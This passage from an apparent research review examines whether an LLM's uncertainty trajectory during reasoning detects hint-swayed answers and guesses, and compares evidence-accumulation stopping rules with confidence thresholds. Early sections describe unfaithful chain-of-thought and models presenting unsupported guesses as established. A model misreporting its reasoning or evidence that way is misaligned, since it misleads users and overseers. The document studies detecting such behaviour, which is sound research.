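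They did track how accurately a probe could tell which option Qwen3-8B had seen in an expert's hint on MMLU questions. Accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. The probes for tool choices also became less accurate early in the reasoning and then recovered. These dips don't show that the model lost confidence, because the information may just be stored in other tokens. Boppana and colleagues found that probes on a single token were near chance in long traces, while probes that combined many tokens worked.

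None of these hint studies tests whether a confidence trajectory identifies answers swayed by a hint better than final-answer confidence does. There is therefore no direct evidence that trajectories are more useful for detecting unfaithful reasoning.

Even with such a test, the labels could be disputed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of three automatic methods for judging faithfulness on the same 10,276 cases. Their overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and for hints that appeal to a user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint at all. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instead uses expert labels for more than 1,000 traces and compares eleven detectors, some based on token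 probabilities. Experts can find steps that don't support the conclusion, but they can't tell from the text what the model computed.

### Guesses

Researchers have tested trajectories even less on guesses. I found no study that labels answers as guesses and compares their uncertainty trajectories with final-answer confidence.

The closest experiment, in *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), gives two models with access to tools prompts that each lack a necessary fact. It labels guesses by pairing each prompt with two hidden versions of the facts, one that makes the model's answer right and one that makes it wrong. In 64 cases where the models needed more evidence, they presented 21 unsupported answers as established, of which 11 were right by luck and 10 were wrong.

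A rule that checked whether the visible evidence supported the answer, without using uncertainty, caught all 21 and made the model look up the missing fact. The model then corrected the ten wrong answers and kept the other eleven.

The design also limits what any trajectory could reveal. The prompt is the same in both hidden versions, so the model's uncertainty can't differ systematically between a lucky guess and an unlucky one. A trajectory could at best separate guesses from supported answers. Scoring it by whether the answers are right would understate how well it identifies guesses, because every lucky guess it flagged would count as a false alarm.

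Guesses can also be better than chance. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models often pick the right option when shown only the options, sometimes by inferring the question. Given the traces from these attempts, GPT-5 could predict which option the model had chosen, but it did no better than chance at judging whether the choice was right.

We don't yet know whether measuring uncertainty would identify these traces as guesses. Without the question, a model should start out uncertain, but if it picks an option and then generates reasoning to support it, its confidence may rise just as it does when the reasoning is sound. Researchers could test this by running Sadi and colleagues' incomplete questions, such as the one about Geronimo's tribe, with reasoning switched on and measuring confidence after each step.

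## Does stopping at an evidence bound beat stopping at a confidence threshold?

Stopping a model early saves computation but risks a wrong answer, so stopping rules are a practical test of accumulation. If accumulated evidence predicts reliability better than the model's current confidence does, stopping at an evidence bound should produce more correct answers than stopping at a confidence threshold for the same number of tokens.

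In the simplest accumulation model, the two rules are identical, since a bound of 2.94 on the log-odds is the same as a threshold of 95% on the probability. They differ in practice because evidence rules usually combine several readings, while confidence rules use only the latest one. Comparing them therefore tests which measurement better estimates the chance that the answer is right.

### Quiz questions revealed clue by clue

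The most direct comparison uses a kind of quiz question that Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) describe in *GRACE*. Each question is a series of clues that get easier and all point to the same answer. A player can interrupt, or "buzz", at any time, but loses points for a wrong answer. After every clue, players have to decide whether they have enough evidence to answer.

*Calibrated Confidence Is Hard to Beat*, presented at ICML 2026, tested GPT-4o on 150 such questions, which people had written to be difficult for machines. It compared three accumulation controllers, programs that decide when to buzz. One was a drift-diffusion model that accumulated agreement among sampled answers, one was designed to maximize the rate of reward, and one took contradictions into account. The baseline buzzed when GPT-4o's stated confidence passed a threshold.

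The confidence-threshold baseline averaged 9.84 points per question, against 7.41, 6.87 and 6.32 for the evidence-bound controllers. Its 95% confidence interval didn't overlap with any of theirs. The paper attributes the result to calibration. Stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.051. The accumulated signal had an error of 0.142, because the sampled answers agreed too early on plausible but wrong names.

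Suppose the first clue fits Rembrandt and Van Gogh equally well, but GPT-4o nearly always answers "Rembrandt". A controller that starts at even odds and doubles the odds on Rembrandt each time it gets that answer will reach 32 to 1 after five answers, well past the coin example's bound of 19 to 1. The true odds are still even, because all five answers are based on the same clue.

Thresholds can also stop too early on plausible names. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026) describes a system built for a quiz contest of this kind. With low confidence thresholds, the system often found the right group of candidates before it had enough evidence to choose between them. Its wrong early answers lowered the expected score, and the developers took this into account when they chose the final threshold.

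The ICML experiment doesn't isolate the effect of accumulation, because the controllers and the baseline used different signals as well as different stopping rules. A threshold on sample agreement might also have lost to a threshold on stated confidence. The baseline had access to accumulated evidence too, since GPT-4o could read all the clues so far before stating its confidence. Adding up the confidence it stated after each clue would have counted the first clue many times.

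The paper concludes that deciding when to stop is nearly trivial for frontier models on these questions, because a threshold already achieves the best available rate of reward. It leaves open that accumulation could help under other conditions, but its explanation suggests this would happen only if stated confidence were poorly calibrated and the samples contained different mistakes instead of the same one.

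GPT-4o is an older model, and 150 questions of one type can't establish a general rule. The clues were also given to the model, whereas a reasoning model writes its own evidence. Even on quiz questions, GPT-4o isn't always well calibrated. Sung and colleagues held live matches between human teams and language models, using 243 questions written to mislead models. GPT-4o buzzed with wrong answers substantially more often than the human teams. Its buzzes were based on token probabilities and a threshold chosen on other questions, so the calibration of one confidence measure on one set of questions may not carry over to a different measure or set.

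### Counting answers from separate traces

Accumulating evidence has worked better across separate traces. ConSol, from Lee and colleagues, uses Wald's test to compare two hypotheses about the two most frequent answers: that the model gives them equally often, or that the leader makes up 50.01% of their combined count. Lee and colleagues chose such close hypotheses to find the most frequent answer even when its lead is tiny.

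They also set β, the acceptable chance of missing a real leader, to about 0.95 instead of a conventional value such as 0.10. They reason that when no answer dominates, the leading answer is less likely to be right, so further sampling is less worthwhile. With α = 0.05, Wald's formula then gives an upper bound of only 0.00048. Each sample that gives the leading answer adds 0.0002 to the running total, and each that gives the runner-up subtracts 0.0002, so the test stops as soon as the leader is three samples ahead.

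The lower bound has almost no effect, because the total could reach it quickly only if the leading answer fell behind, and the program would then treat the other answer as the leader. ConSol is therefore much simpler than its statistics suggest, and it lacks Wald's error guarantee. If 60% of samples give one answer and 40% give another, stopping at a lead of three picks the less frequent answer 23% of the time. With a 90/10 split, it does so only 0.1% of the time.

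This works reasonably well because one answer usually dominates. Across five combinations of model and benchmark, ConSol used 64% to 89% fewer tokens than self-consistency with 40 traces. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, and in one case it rose from 70% to 80%, a difference of only three questions out of 30. A variant of the test needed 63 traces for one difficult geometry problem. By then, the correct answer had appeared nine times and each of the next three most common answers six times.

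Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026) use earlier questions to decide how large a lead is enough in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*. Their hypothesis is that the most frequent answer so far is the one the model would give most often if sampled indefinitely. Their rule stops when the probability of this hypothesis reaches 1 − δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of error. With two possible answers, the required lead is

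ln[(1 − δ)/δ] / ln[p/(1 − p)]

rounded up, where p is the probability of the model's favourite answer. With p = 0.6 and δ = 0.05, this gives a lead of 8, exactly as in the coin example.

When there are more answers, the rule requires an estimate of how the model typically divides its probability among them, which is made from earlier questions. An exact calculation quickly becomes too slow, so Huang and colleagues count the two most frequent answers separately and combine the rest. They prove that this simplification loses no efficiency as δ approaches zero, provided that the model's probabilities for the question are known, but not which answer each belongs to.

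The table shows results on commonsense questions at a required certainty of 99%. The baseline is an earlier adaptive rule that doesn't use information from other questions.

| Model | Samples, baseline | Samples, Bayesian | Right answers, baseline | Right answers, Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 8.04 | 6.23 | 87.6% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 5.13 | 86.0% | 85.8% |
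| Llama-3.1-405B | 12.03 | 9.10 | 90.0% | 89.3% |

The Bayesian rule used 23% to 32% fewer samples with similar accuracy, partly because it exceeded the required certainty by less. In a simulation with a target of 95%, the baseline identified the most probable answer 99.5% of the time using 24.6 samples on average, while the Bayesian rule did so 96.4% of the time using 12.4. On the commonsense questions with the same target, the Bayesian rule stopped after one sample for two of the three models, because a single sample already gave the model's most probable answer more than 95% of the time.

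### The favourite answer may be wrong

The baseline in the table always identified the model's favourite answer, but that answer was wrong 10% to 14% of the time, and more sampling could not correct it. Huang and colleagues report that the correct answer was the favourite in 87.6% of cases and among the top two in 93.3%. They list wrong favourites as a limitation of their method.

Sampling under either rule can therefore give strong evidence about which answer the model tends to give, but little about whether that answer is right. The log-odds that an answer is the favourite can grow without limit. But if favourites are right 87.6% of the time, an answer known to be the favourite has log-odds of only 1.96 of being right, below the coin example's bound of 2.94. The share of samples that agree adds some information, but it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

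These rules assume that answers are independent, which is defensible when the answers are treated as samples of the model's behaviour, because each comes from a separate run. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, independence is guaranteed because they repeatedly drew answers at random from 40 stored ones. But the answers aren't independent evidence about the world, because they all share the model's misunderstandings, which is why Althoubi found so many identical wrong answers.

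### Agreement within one trace

Forced answers from a single trace aren't independent even as samples of the model's behaviour. If a model has to answer after 4,000 tokens and again after 4,064, the second answer shares about 98% of its reasoning with the first. A mistake at token 1,000 can influence every later answer, so twenty matching answers may provide little more evidence than one.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced an early stopping rule based on such agreement in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*. Certaindex measures how settled an answer is. For a single trace, they force an answer at regular intervals, such as every 64 tokens, and stop when a large enough share of the most recent answers match the latest one. The rule ignores answers that contain words such as "wait" or "hmm".

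On three mathematics benchmarks, the rule saved 11% to 29% of tokens at the same accuracy in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Stopping at the earliest correct answer could in principle save much more, but finding that point took the answer key, which a stopping rule doesn't have. On one benchmark, a model typically wrote 2,700 tokens but could give the correct answer after 830.

Fu and colleagues note that answers often stabilise whether or not they are correct. Their rule is designed to predict the model's answer at the end of the trace, so it can save computation even if it doesn't detect errors. Their proof that stopping is safe assumes that the model's output probabilities eventually settle and that enough matching answers show when this has happened. A model that keeps giving the same wrong intermediate answer for a while could meet the rule's criterion too soon.

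### Adding up entropy readings

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for accumulation within a trace. It proposes that a trace switches abruptly from an uncertain phase to a confident one. The paper lines up the traces at their steepest fall in entropy before averaging them, which exaggerates the switch. Its stopping rule is more informative than these averages.

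Every 128 tokens, the rule forces an answer and measures its average token entropy, H. It then computes

Z = ln [P(H | confident phase) / P(H | uncertain phase)]

from probabilities estimated on 100 earlier traces. The rule adds each Z to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and stops at a bound. This procedure, CUSUM, is a standard way to detect a change in a stream of data. It is essentially Wald's test with the lower bound replaced by a fresh start.

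The table compares CUSUM with DEER and Dynasor. DEER stops when confidence in a single forced answer passes a threshold, and Dynasor is the system that uses Certaindex. The figures are averages over three models and three benchmarks.

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full reasoning | 64.3% | 13,814 |
| CUSUM | 63.1% | 12,413 |
| DEER | 59.8% | 12,558 |
| Dynasor | 58.7% | 12,608 |

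CUSUM was more accurate than the other two rules and used slightly fewer tokens. Xu and colleagues also varied each rule's setting on one benchmark. CUSUM had the best trade-off between accuracy and tokens for all three models, so its advantage on that benchmark doesn't depend on one badly chosen threshold.

The likely reason is that confidence often rises briefly and then falls. In 63% of one model's traces on AIME 2025, entropy indicated confidence at some point and uncertainty later. On these traces, DEER lost 14.6 percentage points of accuracy, Dynasor lost 8.7 and CUSUM only 1.5. The size of the difference is uncertain, because this breakdown implies that full reasoning was right about 62% of the time, while the main results give 41% for the same model and benchmark.

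The bounds are too high for the running total to be evidence in Wald's sense. Xu and colleagues set them at 35, 65 and 125, depending on the model. If the readings were independent, a bound of 7 would allow about one false alarm per thousand readings, and a bound of 35 would allow fewer than one in a million billion. They estimate that reaching these bounds takes about 40 to 95 readings after the change, or roughly 5,000 to 12,000 tokens.

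Xu and colleagues explain the high bounds as a safety margin, because accuracy keeps improving for about 20 readings after the switch. They acknowledge that successive readings depend on each other and cite a proof that this kind of detector can still find a change. But that proof doesn't make the formula for false alarms valid for dependent readings. In practice, CUSUM requires entropy to stay low for a long time, which is useful whether or not the model accumulates evidence.

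CUSUM also doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It saved 13.0% of tokens on traces that settled on a correct answer, and 95.7% of those answers remained correct. It saved 20.4% on traces that settled on a wrong answer, and every answer was still wrong. The final total was higher on average for correct traces, so Xu and colleagues also used it to weight votes. With 64 traces per question, this raised one model's accuracy on AIME 2025 by 3.33 points over ordinary voting, or one question out of 30.

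### Several readings or one?

A stopping rule can benefit from several readings without adding them up to a bound. Li, He and colleagues (2026) propose one such rule, TRACE, in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*. It uses only the last few forced answers, usually five. It scores each distinct answer by a weighted average of the share of those readings that gave it and the model's average confidence when it did. It stops when the highest score passes a threshold, typically 0.8. Because TRACE discards earlier readings, moderate evidence can't build up over a long period and trigger a stop.

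Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, TRACE was 2.3 to 5.1 percentage points more accurate than DEER, depending on the model, and used fewer tokens. It was 1.2 to 2.0 points less accurate than full reasoning. Li, He and colleagues also tested its two parts, agreement and confidence, separately. Stopping on agreement alone could accept answers that were consistently wrong, while stopping on confidence alone could end a trace before the answer had settled. The combination did best or tied for best on every benchmark.

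These results show that several readings are better than one but, as with trajectory scores, perhaps only because averaging removes noise. Evidence that accumulation itself helps would require CUSUM to beat a windowed average, such as TRACE, on the same readings, and neither paper includes that comparison.

Taking more readings before stopping isn't always enough, either. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) varied the confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.97 and, separately, the number of consecutive answers that had to agree. On two difficult benchmarks, no setting of either signal saved many tokens without stopping too many traces at the wrong point.

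Some of DEER's weakness comes from overconfident models. For Qwen3 models, which tend to be overconfident, DEER also requires the model to end its reasoning on its own after giving a trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested this requirement and the confidence threshold separately on MATH-500. Using only the confidence threshold gave the lowest accuracy, lower than using only the other requirement.

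### When a plain threshold works

A single confidence threshold can work well when the confidence is well calibrated. Boppana and colleagues stopped reasoning traces when a probe on the model's activations reached 95% confidence in an answer. On MMLU, this kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. Many MMLU questions need little reasoning, so the rule would probably save fewer tokens on harder questions.

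How researchers choose the threshold also matters. *LEV* (2026) studies looped models, which do extra computation by running the same layers repeatedly instead of writing out their reasoning. When one model stopped after a single pass, its answers were correct 94.8% of the time on the data used to set the threshold but only 78.9% of the time on new questions, at almost the same confidence. The paper then set the threshold on unlabelled questions of the kind the model would face, by checking how often early answers matched those from the deepest computation. Set this way, a plain threshold on the top probability came within 0.2 percentage points of a trained stopping rule that used more information.

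A trained signal may also be steady enough that further readings add little. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains a predictor of when a model can stop reasoning, and takes a majority vote over the predictor's recent outputs to guard against isolated errors. The predictor's output usually stays low, rises sharply near the stopping point and rarely falls back, so the number of predictions in the vote makes little difference.
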